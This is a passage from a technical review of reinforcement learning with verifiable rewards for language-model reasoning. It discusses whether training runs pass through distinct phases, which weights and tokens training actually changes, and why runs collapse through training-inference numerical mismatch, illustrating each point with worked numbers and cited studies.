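where z_v is the score of action v, π(v) its probability, r(v) its reward and η the learning rate. A rare action barely moves, however good it is. Yao and colleagues demonstrate this with three actions, and the following numbers illustrate the same effect:

| Action | Reward | Early probability | Early change | Later probability | Later change |
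|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.5 | 50% | +0.120η | 98% | 0 |
| Rare but better | 1 | 1% | +0.007η | 1% | +0.005η |
| Wrong | 0 | 49% | −0.127η | 1% | −0.005η |

Early in training, the familiar action becomes more likely and the wrong one less likely. Once the familiar action dominates, the average reward is about 0.5, so only the rare action still earns more than the average. The rare action then becomes more likely, slowly at first and then quickly, as in the earlier toy model of a single problem, so its rise looks like a late jump.

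The example depends on one correct action earning more than another, whereas RLVR usually gives every correct answer the same reward. If the familiar action also earned a reward of 1, its reward would never fall below the average, and the rare action would never displace it. Yao and colleagues reply that the probability ratios in the update create differences between correct answers. However, clipping limits these differences, and nothing ensures that they benefit the better answer.

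The assumption makes more sense if each action is a strategy and its reward is how often the strategy succeeds. Chen, Li and Zou (2025) analyze this case in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, later retitled *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs*. If the model's initial accuracy is higher than the success rate of every strategy except the best, training quickly settles on the best one. If the second-best strategy succeeds more often than the model does on average, training reinforces that strategy too, which delays the best one. The paper calls this delay the entanglement stage.

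With the numbers in the table, accuracy starts at 26%, and the entanglement stage ends when it passes 50%, the familiar strategy's success rate. This is an unusually precise boundary. The theory also gives a limit on how long the stage can last, which grows faster than exponentially with

$$\gamma = \frac{1-\pi(\text{second-best})}{\pi(\text{best})}$$

In the paper's example, the model initially uses the second-best strategy 70% of the time and the best one 5% of the time, so γ is 6. But the formula gives only an upper limit on the wait, so a large value doesn't prove the wait will be long.

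Chen and colleagues tested the theory on long arithmetic expressions, which the model could simplify in different numbers of lines. They could therefore identify each strategy by counting lines, without a language model as judge. The best strategy took over quickly during RLVR with one set of fine-tuning examples, but took much longer with another. The theory assumes that each strategy's success rate stays fixed, which was sometimes true in their experiments. That assumption conflicts with the hierarchical account, in which execution improves first.

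Other results suggest the opposite order from the one Yao and colleagues propose. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a zero-RL project with a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early and then leveled off while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper calls the first phase discovery and the second sharpening. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run didn't show an early expansion, but its losses at pass@256 came mostly after step 150. In the 20-pass run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, more problems were newly solvable after two passes than after twenty. ProRL's gains from prolonged training fit Yao and colleagues' account better, but its developers also reset the reference model during training. Yao and colleagues report pass@k only for their finished models, so it is unclear whether pass@k fell before it rose.

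### Does entropy mark a boundary?

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) documented a sharp fall in token entropy. According to *ENVS* (2026), they found that with four algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, updates favored already likely tokens throughout training, which lowers entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports that entropy falls faster on prompts that resemble the training problems.

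Cui and colleagues also fitted a relation between entropy H and performance R, which *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) gives as

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

with constants a and b. To take illustrative values, let a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. An entropy of 0.69, an even choice between two tokens, then gives a score of 0.40. An entropy of 0.1 gives 0.58, and zero entropy gives the maximum of 0.60. If entropy halved every 50 steps from 0.69, the score would gain about 0.12 in the first 50 steps and 0.08 in all the steps after that. A chart would seem to show a fast phase and a slow one, but the same equation would produce both.

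The relation doesn't hold for every algorithm. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, with GSPO, and with versions of both that learn only from answers with negative advantages. Entropy collapsed under GRPO but fell and then rose under the other three. Yet all four models solved 59–62% of the problems on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition. The later rise in entropy therefore depends on the algorithm and isn't necessary for higher accuracy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* leaves open whether entropy affects performance, since one method that deliberately lowered entropy also improved results.

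Token entropy is also a poor guide to the variety of strategies. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's token entropy stayed almost flat while its planning phrases became more diverse. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a computed example in which token entropy rises from 6.85 to 7.27 while strategy entropy drops from 2.77 to 2.14.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, measured the model's activations instead. Their main measure, effective rank, is roughly the number of independent directions over which the activations spread:

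$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\Bigr)$$

where p_j is the share of direction j. Two equal directions give 2, while a 90–10 split gives about 1.4. During GRPO training on about 8,000 competition problems, effective rank rose in a Qwen model and fell in a Llama model, although both improved. Another measure, which compares the rank at each point in an answer with its average up to then, rose in both models. Wrong answers often scored higher than right ones on both measures. If widening activations defined a phase of exploration, the Qwen model would enter it and the Llama model would not.

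### One curve for the whole run

Phases may be unnecessary for describing the reward. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a single curve to the average score on 1,000 held-out problems:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here C is the computation used so far, R₀ is the initial score, and A is the ceiling on the score. C_mid is the computation at which the curve reaches half of the total gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. The longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 7,400 steps and used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). A curve fitted to the first half of that run, with A = 0.645 and B = 1.70, closely predicted the second half.

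With B at 1.70, a run has made 2% of its total gain at one-tenth of C_mid, 24% at half, 76% at twice and 98% at ten times. On a logarithmic axis, this looks like a slow start, a rapid middle and a plateau, but a single equation produces all three. To look for a real boundary, researchers can plot log(f/(1 − f)) against log C, where f is the share of the total gain achieved so far. If the equation holds, the points form a straight line with slope B, and a phase boundary would appear as a bend or break.

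The smooth fit is weakest at the start of training, when many of the reported shifts took place. Khatri and colleagues observed a fast, nearly linear rise during roughly the first pass through the problems, about 1,000 steps in most runs, before the curve took its usual shape. They normally leave the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit. Including those hours barely changed the fit to the longest run, but they make up only 1.5% of that run, so even a clear break there would have had little effect on the fit.

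The researchers also started from a model that they had fine-tuned on reasoning traces, so a base model might behave differently. They tested it only every 100 steps, and an average over 1,000 problems can hide jumps on individual problems. A close fit doesn't show that the equation is right. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), this curve and a straight line against the logarithm of computation both explained more than 99% of the variation on average, although only the curve has a ceiling.

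### When is a phase more than a label?

*The Imitation Game* (2026) divides a 190-step run of Qwen3-8B into rapid improvement up to step 40 and gradual refinement afterward. It also reports no sudden jumps, so the flattening curve could be divided just as well at a nearby step.

A training setting can also create an apparent boundary between phases. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked features inside a model and found that about 86% of their total growth came before step 50, mostly in features related to answer format. Accuracy then seemed to plateau because the learning rate was shrinking on schedule. When training continued from the plateau at a constant learning rate for 2,000 steps, accuracy under lenient scoring rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

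Like any genuine transition, a phase boundary should recur with other seeds and appear without a change in the settings. The trends in at least two separately measured quantities should also change at the same step, and a curve with a break should predict the rest of the run better than a smooth one. The change in how OLMo-3 wrote "wait" after step 1,000 doesn't qualify, because it comes from a single run, which can't show that a boundary recurs.

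*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) shows what evidence of successive phases could look like. Between steps 256 and 512 of Pythia-1.4B's pretraining, two measures of how its activations change from layer to layer jumped together. One of them, the share of activations in what the paper calls the working phase, rose from almost zero to a large majority. That share largely explains the jump in the other measure, so the two are not independent.

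None of the proposed divisions of an RLVR run meets all these conditions:

| Account | Measured | Models | Boundary | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Certainty of execution, variety of planning phrases | Eight text and image models | No step given | Phases overlap, and most models lack the full sequence |
| Yao and colleagues | Action probabilities in theory, entropy and pass@k in real runs | Three-action example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.2-3B | When a rare, better action starts to displace a common one | Shown only in the example |
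| Chen and colleagues | Frequency and success rate of each strategy | Simplified theory, fine-tuned language models | When accuracy passes the second-best strategy's success rate | No test of the predicted crossing point |
| *Ring-Zero* | pass@1 and pass@1024 | One trillion-parameter model | When pass@1024 levels off | A smooth approach to a ceiling would look the same |
| Khatri and colleagues | Held-out score | Mainly one 8B model | After about one pass through the problems | Including the early stretch barely changes the fit |
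| *The Imitation Game* | Reward | Qwen3-8B | Step 40 | No break in the curve |

The account by Chen, Li and Zou is the easiest to test because it predicts the boundary from measurable quantities. The second-best strategy should become more common until the model's accuracy passes roughly that strategy's success rate, and then less common. Researchers could check this on saved checkpoints from several seeds. But each problem has its own strategies and success rates, so a run on thousands of problems could cross many small boundaries at different steps and still produce a smooth average.

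## Which parameters and tokens does training change?

If reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what a base model already does, it might leave most of the model unchanged. Researchers have checked this by comparing models' parameters (weights) and next-token probabilities before and after training. They found changes concentrated in a few places, but such changes can still have a large effect on behavior.

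### How many weights change?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models with the versions they were trained from. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In R1-Zero, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged, but about 94 billion still changed.

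The changed weights were spread fairly evenly across the layers, and the changes weren't confined to a few shared directions. However, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (a survey by Hu et al.) cites work in which the strongest direction of change accounted for nearly all of the gain in reasoning. Both findings can be true if most of the other directions contribute little to that gain.

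Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a training run with a different random seed. Of the weights that changed in one run, 60.5% also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. The runs apparently used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so the overlap isn't direct evidence about RLVR.

They also repeated training, updating only the weights that had changed in the first run and freezing the rest. With PRIME, a method that samples new answers and also scores their intermediate steps, the restricted model solved 72.2% of MATH-500, compared with 69.8% after ordinary training. The two final models had the same values for 90.5% of their weights. Some of this agreement is expected, because the frozen weights had ended the first run close to their starting values. Identifying which weights to freeze also requires a full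 training run.

Training without reinforcement learning can also leave most weights unchanged. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on correct answers it had sampled itself, about 91% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run made almost no difference to how many weights changed. They conclude that sparse change comes mainly from training on text close to what the model would already write.

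### What rounding hides

Many of the "unchanged" weights may have changed by too little to show in the stored values. Developers usually store models in bfloat16, a 16-bit floating-point format with only seven fraction bits. The gap between neighboring values grows with the size of the number. Between 1/64 and 1/32, the gap is 2⁻¹³, about 0.000122.

bfloat16 can represent a weight of 0.0234375 exactly, and the next larger value it can represent is about 0.0235596. With Adam, the usual optimizer, a single update is typically about as large as the learning rate, for example 0.000003. Adding that to the weight gives 0.0234405, which rounds back to 0.0234375 because that is the nearest value bfloat16 can represent. The same update would move a much smaller weight, such as 0.000183, by about three representable values.

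The update isn't lost, because training software normally keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights. Small updates accumulate there, and 21 of them in the same direction would carry the larger weight past the halfway point of 0.000061 and change its bfloat16 value. (Limited precision may also contribute to collapses, but here it matters only for measurement.)

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured this effect in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, which the optimizer uses to compute the update, but about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO. More than 99% of the 32-bit values changed per step,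 but only 0.61% of the bfloat16 values did. In FP16, a 16-bit format with finer spacing between values, 2.4% changed, and in an 8-bit format 0.07% did.

Those figures are for single steps, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues compared the start and end of whole runs. But their method can miss small changes because it treats values that differ by no more than 0.00001 as equal. A weight could double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged, even though bfloat16 can represent more than 100 values between the two.

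Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the comparison with a test that follows bfloat16's spacing:

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Supervised fine-tuning | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO | 68.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL, over 3,000 steps | 38.4% |
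| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO | 91.7% |

Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than fine-tuning, but ProRL's long run changed more than 60% of the model's weights. Most of the apparent sparsity vanished when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that more updates were large enough to register. Learning rates are usually lower in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning, which may explain part of the difference between them. Zhu and colleagues, like Miahi and Belilovsky, also cite a finding from *RL's Razor* that sparsity largely disappears when the whole run uses 32-bit numbers.

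The number of weights that training changes also depends on the optimizer. In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), a common version of Adam changed about 10% of Qwen3-8B's weights, while plain gradient descent changed about 0.01% and performed competitively. This suggests that the number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

### Where the visible changes fall

Rounding may not explain everything, because it doesn't determine where the updates accumulate. In the example, 21 updates in one direction were enough to change the stored value. If a weight of that size stays the same for thousands of steps, its updates must have been much smaller or mostly canceled out.

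Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR runs that started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they report, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either run of a pair changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along rows or columns of the weight matrices. However, *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the updates of two models trained with reinforcement learning were nearly orthogonal, so two runs can change many of the same weights without changing them in the same way.

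Zhu and colleagues approximated each weight matrix using only its strongest directions and called the largest entries in that approximation principal weights. Visible RLVR updates fell on principal weights less often than chance and on small weights more often, whereas supervised fine-tuning tended to change the principal weights. The researchers attribute this to the geometry of the pretrained model, which they say steers small updates away from the model's most sensitive directions.

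Rounding would produce much of the same pattern, because it hides updates to large weights, and principal weights tend to be large. In one test, the researchers rotated the weight matrices in certain layers without changing the model's output. The overlap between runs then fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. They take this as causal evidence for geometry, but rotation also changes which individual weights are large, so rounding would move the visible updates too.

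Other evidence depends less on individual weights. RLVR rotated the strongest directions of the weight matrices only slightly, while fine-tuning rotated them much more, including in a pair of 14-billion-parameter models with similar mathematics scores. When Zhu and colleagues trained small add-on matrices instead of the full weights, aligning these matrices with the strongest directions gave no clear benefit, and the runs often collapsed early at high learning rates. Repeating the tests on individual weights entirely in 32-bit numbers would show how much of the remaining pattern is due to rounding.

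The number of changed weights also predicts behavior poorly. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that how much a model forgets when it learns a new task is predicted by the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on that task, but not by the sparsity of the updates. Reinforcement learning kept this divergence smaller than supervised fine-tuning did, even without a KL penalty. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning stays close to the base model, but the evidence comes from output probabilities rather than weights.

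### Training only on forking tokens

Output probabilities show which choices training changes. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang and colleagues separated forking tokens from the rest by their entropy. If one token has a probability of 99.9% and another has 0.1%, the entropy is

$$-0.999\ln 0.999 - 0.001\ln 0.001 \approx 0.008$$

At a three-way fork, where "so", "but" and "wait" have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, it is

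$$-0.5\ln 0.5 - 0.3\ln 0.3 - 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx 1.03$$

An even three-way split would give an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10. Entropy is calculated for each position in the text, so the same word can be a high-entropy fork in one sentence and nearly certain in another.

The researchers trained Qwen3 base models with DAPO. In each batch, they ranked all the tokens by entropy, updated the model on the top 20% and ignored the rest. The table compares this with ordinary DAPO:

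| Model | AIME 2024, all tokens → top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens → top 20% | Six-benchmark average | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% → 34.6% | 25.4% → 26.3% | 53.7% → 54.2% | 4,022 → 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2% → 50.4% | 38.1% → 42.9% | 61.4% → 64.4% | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8% → 63.5% | 45.6% → 56.7% | 66.6% → 70.7% | 5,849 → 7,227 |

Training on only the top 20% of tokens, rather than all of them, did no harm to the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters, and clearly helped the two larger ones. Training the smallest model on only the other 80% made it much worse. The exact cutoff mattered little for that model, but the larger ones did slightly worse with the top 10% than with the top 20%.

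The evidence for the apparent scaling trend comes from three model sizes and mainly from the AIME, where a gain of 11 points means solving about three more problems. On MATH-500, the 32-billion-parameter model improved by half a point. Answers also became longer at every size, so some of the benefit may come from extra reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on low-entropy tokens reduces exploration, since overall entropy stayed higher when they left those tokens out of training.

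The result is weaker outside the Qwen family. Llama-3.1-8B solved only about 1% of the training problems and often repeated itself, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct answers from Qwen3-32B. Training on forking tokens then did better than ordinary DAPO, but both scores were low, and the researchers consider this result less convincing.

### Later tests of the claim about forks

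*What Broke & Why* provides the strongest numerical evidence that training mostly changes high-entropy tokens. It compares a base model with the same model after 200 steps of training. Across 2,048 token positions from 32 mathematics prompts, the rank correlation between a token's entropy and how much training changed it was 0.95. The top 10% of tokens by entropy accounted for 70.3% of the total change, and the top half for 99.8%.

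Some of this concentration would occur even if training pushed equally hard everywhere, because the same push barely moves a probability near 0 or 1, as in the toy model of a single problem. A push that multiplies a token's odds by 2.7 raises its probability from 50% to 73% at an even two-way fork, but only from 0.1% to about 0.27% for an unlikely token. The correlation therefore shows where behavior changes most easily, but it doesn't show that the learning signal is useful only at forks.

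*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, also found that training substantially changes the model's probabilities at only a minority of positions. Whether these include positions where the base model was confident depends partly on the algorithm. The team compared the trained and base models' probabilities at every position in text written by the trained models. More than 98% of positions barely differed for the SimpleRL version of Qwen2.5-32B, and more than 83% for the DAPO version. SimpleRL's larger changes were mostly at forks, but DAPO's also included many tokens about which the base model had been confident. In two runs on a smaller model, raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 produced more of these changes.

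High entropy can reflect a real choice between methods, but it can also mean the model is confused. According to *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026), low-entropy tokens look much the same in right and wrong answers, while high-entropy tokens are more common in wrong ones. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) likewise found higher entropy in failed answers.

Training only on selected tokens can also be less stable. High-entropy positions often produce low-probability tokens, and *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) notes that overemphasizing these may add noise to the updates, so it selects tokens using both entropy and probability. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) reports that selective training can fail, with answers getting shorter or reasoning becoming unstable. But it selected tokens by how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier text, so its result isn't a failed replication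 of the original experiment.

### How a small change can have a large effect

One different choice near the start can change the rest of an answer. Suppose a model begins a geometry problem with coordinates 5% of the time and with similar triangles otherwise. Coordinates lead to the right answer 80% of the time and triangles 10%, so the model's accuracy is 13.5%. If training raises the probability of starting with coordinates to 90% and changes nothing else, accuracy rises to 73%. In a 5,000-token answer, the model's probabilities have changed at only one position, or 0.02% of the text, but almost every later token may be different.

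The Qwen Pilot Team tested this directly by having the base model write most of an answer while the trained model chose a small fraction of the tokens. As the trained model chose more tokens, accuracy rose toward the trained model's level. In the reverse test, a similarly small number of choices by the base model lowered the trained model's accuracy to the base model's level. The differences between the two models at those few positions were therefore enough to account for the accuracy gain from training.

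At those positions, training mostly moved probability among tokens that the base model already considered plausible. This fits amplification at the level of single tokens, but it doesn't show whether whole solutions are new. Suppose a solution needs ten unusual choices, each with a probability of 5% before training and 80% after. The base model would make all ten about once in 10 trillion attempts, and the trained model would do so in about 11% of attempts. The solution would be new in practice, even though the base model could already make each choice.

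### Were these measures followed through a sudden shift?

None of these studies tracked weights or token probabilities through a documented jump in reward or answer length. Mukherjee and colleagues found that, in one PRIME run, the share of unchanged weights fell gradually and leveled off near 80%. Zhu and colleagues compared steps 240, 720 and 1,200 of another run and found that more weights had changed at each later step, but the pattern of stripes stayed the same. A short transition could easily fall between checkpoints that far apart.

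The closest thing to an abrupt internal change is in Wang and colleagues' run on Qwen3-14B. They took answers written by the final model and found the 20% of positions where each checkpoint had the highest entropy. They then calculated how many of these positions matched the base model's:

| Training step | 16 | 112 | 160 | 480 | 800 | 864 | 1,280 | 1,360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the base model | 98.9% | 98.7% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 87.5% | 87.1% | 86.7% |

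Nearly all of the change took place in two short intervals, between steps 112 and 160 and between steps 800 and 864, although Wang and colleagues describe it as gradual. The learning rate was constant, so it doesn't explain the timing. They published the overlaps without reward or accuracy for the same steps, so we can't tell whether behavior changed too. The overlap also hardly moved during the 640 steps between the two intervals, which is odd because training continued, so a problem with the checkpoints or the measurement is possible.

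To test whether a jump in reward reflects gradual amplification or a genuine transition, researchers could save checkpoints every few steps around the jump and compare their token probabilities on a fixed set of answers. If the probabilities changed at a steady rate while the reward jumped, gradual amplification would be the better explanation. A burst of change at the same step as the jump would suggest a genuine transition, provided it recurred in other runs.

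## Why do training runs suddenly collapse?

Some runs improve steadily and then lose most of their gains in a short time. In *When Speed Kills Stability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe four such failures at ByteDance. They were using GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems over several turns with tools, sampling 16 rollouts for each of 64 problems per step. The gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) exploded and the reward collapsed. The standard fixes they tried didn't work. They later revised the post, limiting its claims to the runs that support them and correcting several derivations and chart readings.

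Researchers apply the word "collapse" to several patterns, which look different in the training logs:

| Pattern | What the logs show | Likely reason that learning stops or reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of entropy | Entropy nears zero, while reward levels off or even rises | Rollouts become alike, so more groups have zero advantage |
| Exploding gradients | The gradient norm spikes and reward falls | A few bad updates damage the parameters |
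| Degenerate long text | Length climbs toward the token limit and reward falls | Repetitive or incoherent answers never finish |
| Decline after mastery | Training reward is high, then reward or held-out accuracy falls | Few problems still give a signal, so noise makes up more of each update |

These patterns can overlap. The incoherent long answers from Mistral-7B in SimpleRL-Zoo are an example of degenerate long text. Recent work on sudden collapse has focused on exploding gradients and the small numerical errors that may cause them.

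### Two programs that disagree about one model

During training, developers run the model in two programs. An inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates the rollouts as fast as possible. A training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron, then processes the rollouts and computes the update. Both load the same parameters, so with exact arithmetic they would give every token the same probability.

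In practice, both programs round their results, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. In bfloat16, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1 after rounding, and so does adding another 0.003. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and 1.006 rounds up to 1.0078. The programs add numbers in different orders, so they compute slightly different probabilities.

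Sometimes the difference between the training and inference engines changes the most likely next token. In a Qwen3-8B example from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", but the training engine, using the same parameters, gave a higher probability to a colon and a new line.

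This training-inference mismatch means that data supposedly sampled from the current model comes from a slightly different one. If μ is the inference engine's probability and π the training engine's, the importance ratio for an answer y with T tokens is

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} = \exp\Bigl(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t\Bigr), \qquad \delta_t = \log\pi(y_t)-\log\mu(y_t)$$

An average log-difference of 0.001 per token adds up to 10 over 10,000 tokens, which makes the ratio e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This requires a consistent bias in one direction. If the differences were the same size but independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they would mostly cancel, and the ratio would usually stay within about 10% of 1.

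Measured differences are of a similar size. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the training and inference engines on answers to 2,048 math problems and estimates a KL divergence of 0.00064 per token for Qwen3-8B and 0.0015 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. This is the average amount by which a token's log-probability is lower in the training engine than in the inference engine, which chose the tokens. With that average gap, a 10,000-token answer is about 1/600 as likely in the training engine as in the inference engine for the first model, and less than a millionth as likely for the second. This ratio must average 1 over all possible answers, weighted by their probability in the inference engine, so a few rare answers have enormous ratios.

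To correct the gradient, the software can multiply each answer's contribution by its ratio, a technique called importance sampling:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

Ordinary GRPO omits this ratio, which biases the update. Its clipping doesn't correct the bias, because the clipped ratio usually compares the training engine's new and old probabilities and leaves out the inference engine's.

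Even a corrected update improves the model as it runs in the training engine, but users get the version that runs in the inference engine. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* that training should optimize the inference engine's version.

### Rounding errors and changing experts

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) traces the mismatch to bfloat16's coarse rounding. FP16 has ten fraction bits instead of seven, so it is eight times as precise. Using it for both training and inference made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

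To test whether this prevents collapse, they selected 1,460 MATH problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound method should bring training accuracy on these problems close to 100%. Where the table gives two peaks, they come from two training frameworks, VeRL and Oat:

| Method | Number format | Peak training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | bfloat16 | 73% and 84% | Collapse |
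| GRPO with capped token ratios | bfloat16 | 82% and 88% | Later collapse |
| GRPO with masked whole-answer ratios | bfloat16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Basic policy gradient with importance ratios | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

Before training, the model was about equally good at mathematics in both formats, scoring 29.9% on the 2024 AIME in bfloat16 and 30.9% in FP16. Keeping bfloat16 for training but using 32-bit numbers for inference also prevented collapse, although inference took nearly three times as long. Only the inference engine's precision changed in that experiment, so the result is strong evidence that the mismatch between training and inference contributed to the collapse.

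Mixture-of-experts models have another source of mismatch. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router selects the few with the highest scores for each token. If two experts are nearly tied for the last selected spot, a rounding error can change which one runs. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Ma and colleagues found that about 10% of the routers chose different experts in the two engines, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

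The proposed remedy, Rollout Routing Replay (R3), records which experts the inference engine chooses and makes the training engine use the same ones. This halved the KL divergence between the two engines to 0.00075, close to the figure for Qwen3-8B, which has no router. In tests on a fine-tuned version of the larger model, with one update per round of sampling, ordinary GRPO collapsed at step 60 and GRPO with capped token ratios at step 105, but GRPO with R3 remained stable until the run ended at step 180. When training started from the base model instead, only ordinary GRPO collapsed, at step 105.

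In the run that collapsed at step 60, the two engines' probabilities eventually differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens. With R3, that share stayed below 0.01%. R3 also prevented collapse in a software-engineering task and in a smaller DeepSeek model.

### Is the mismatch a cause or a symptom?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, argue that the mismatch grows as training changes the parameters, so it is not just a fixed rounding problem. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 competition problems, validation accuracy collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch surged. The gradient norm also rose late in training, which they interpret as growing noise, since the useful signal should shrink as the model learns its training problems.

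Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch low, which wouldn't happen if the rounding errors were independent of training. The researchers suspect that large, noisy updates push the parameters into regions where small numerical differences have larger effects, but they didn't measure this directly. Training on only a quarter of the problems delayed the collapse slightly, so the collapse didn't depend on how many times the model had seen each problem.

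Their explanation of why a lower learning rate helps rests on a standard inequality. For small learning rates η, the expected improvement in reward is at least roughly

$$\eta\,\|\nabla J\|^2+\eta\,\langle\nabla J,b\rangle-\frac{L}{2}\,\eta^2\,\bigl(\sigma^2+\|b\|^2\bigr)$$

where b is the systematic error in the gradient, σ² is the random noise, and L limits how quickly the gradient can change. Cutting η to a tenth makes progress ten times slower but shrinks the last term, the noise penalty, a hundredfold. The middle term shrinks only tenfold, in step with progress. A lower learning rate therefore gives better protection against random noise than against the bias that the mismatch introduces.

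*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduces VeXact, an inference engine built to test what happens with no mismatch at all, which changing the precision or the learning rate doesn't show. VeXact shares the training engine's model code and performs additions in a fixed order, so both engines produce exactly the same probabilities.

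The first experiment used REINFORCE, which makes a single update per batch, to train Qwen3-30B-A3B. With vLLM, the run began to deteriorate after step 280. Training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, training reward reached 0.753 and validation reward reached 0.534. The mismatch was the only intended difference between the runs, so it was a cause of this collapse.

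They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. When the training engine recalculated the old probabilities, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to nearly zero between steps 1,610 and 1,665. When the software instead used the old probabilities recorded by the inference engine, reward fell to about 0.4 but didn't reach zero. With VeXact, reward stayed near 0.93, and it was also stable with two other random seeds.

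The second method failed even though the ratio used the correct old probabilities, because the gradient still came from the training engine. In the first ten steps of a related run, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction given their advantages, compared with none when using VeXact.

These results contradict the view that the mismatch is merely a symptom of poor optimization, but they are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the learning rate controls how fast the mismatch grows. The most plausible explanation is a feedback loop in which rounding differences distort the updates, and the distorted updates change the parameters in ways that increase the mismatch between the engines. Developers could interrupt this loop by reducing either the initial mismatch or the size of the updates.

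The evidence on FP16 also fits this explanation better than a purely numerical one. Zhang and colleagues' FP16 run collapsed much like their bfloat16 run, but Qi and colleagues' FP16 runs stayed stable. FP16 greatly reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it, so the remaining mismatch could still grow if other settings are unfavorable. The two teams used different models, data and algorithms in their main tests, and nobody has repeated both sets of experiments under the same conditions.

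VeXact's results don't show that mismatch causes every collapse. The experiments covered mathematics, and a run without mismatch could still fail because of a flawed reward or a learning rate that is too high.

### Remedies and what they cost

Using the exact importance ratio removes the bias, but a few huge ratios can dominate an update. Li and Liu (2025) describe a choice between bias, which pushes the model toward the wrong solution, and variance, which can stall training. Truncation is a compromise that caps each ratio at a limit, often 2 or 3, while masking discards tokens or answers whose ratios exceed the limit.

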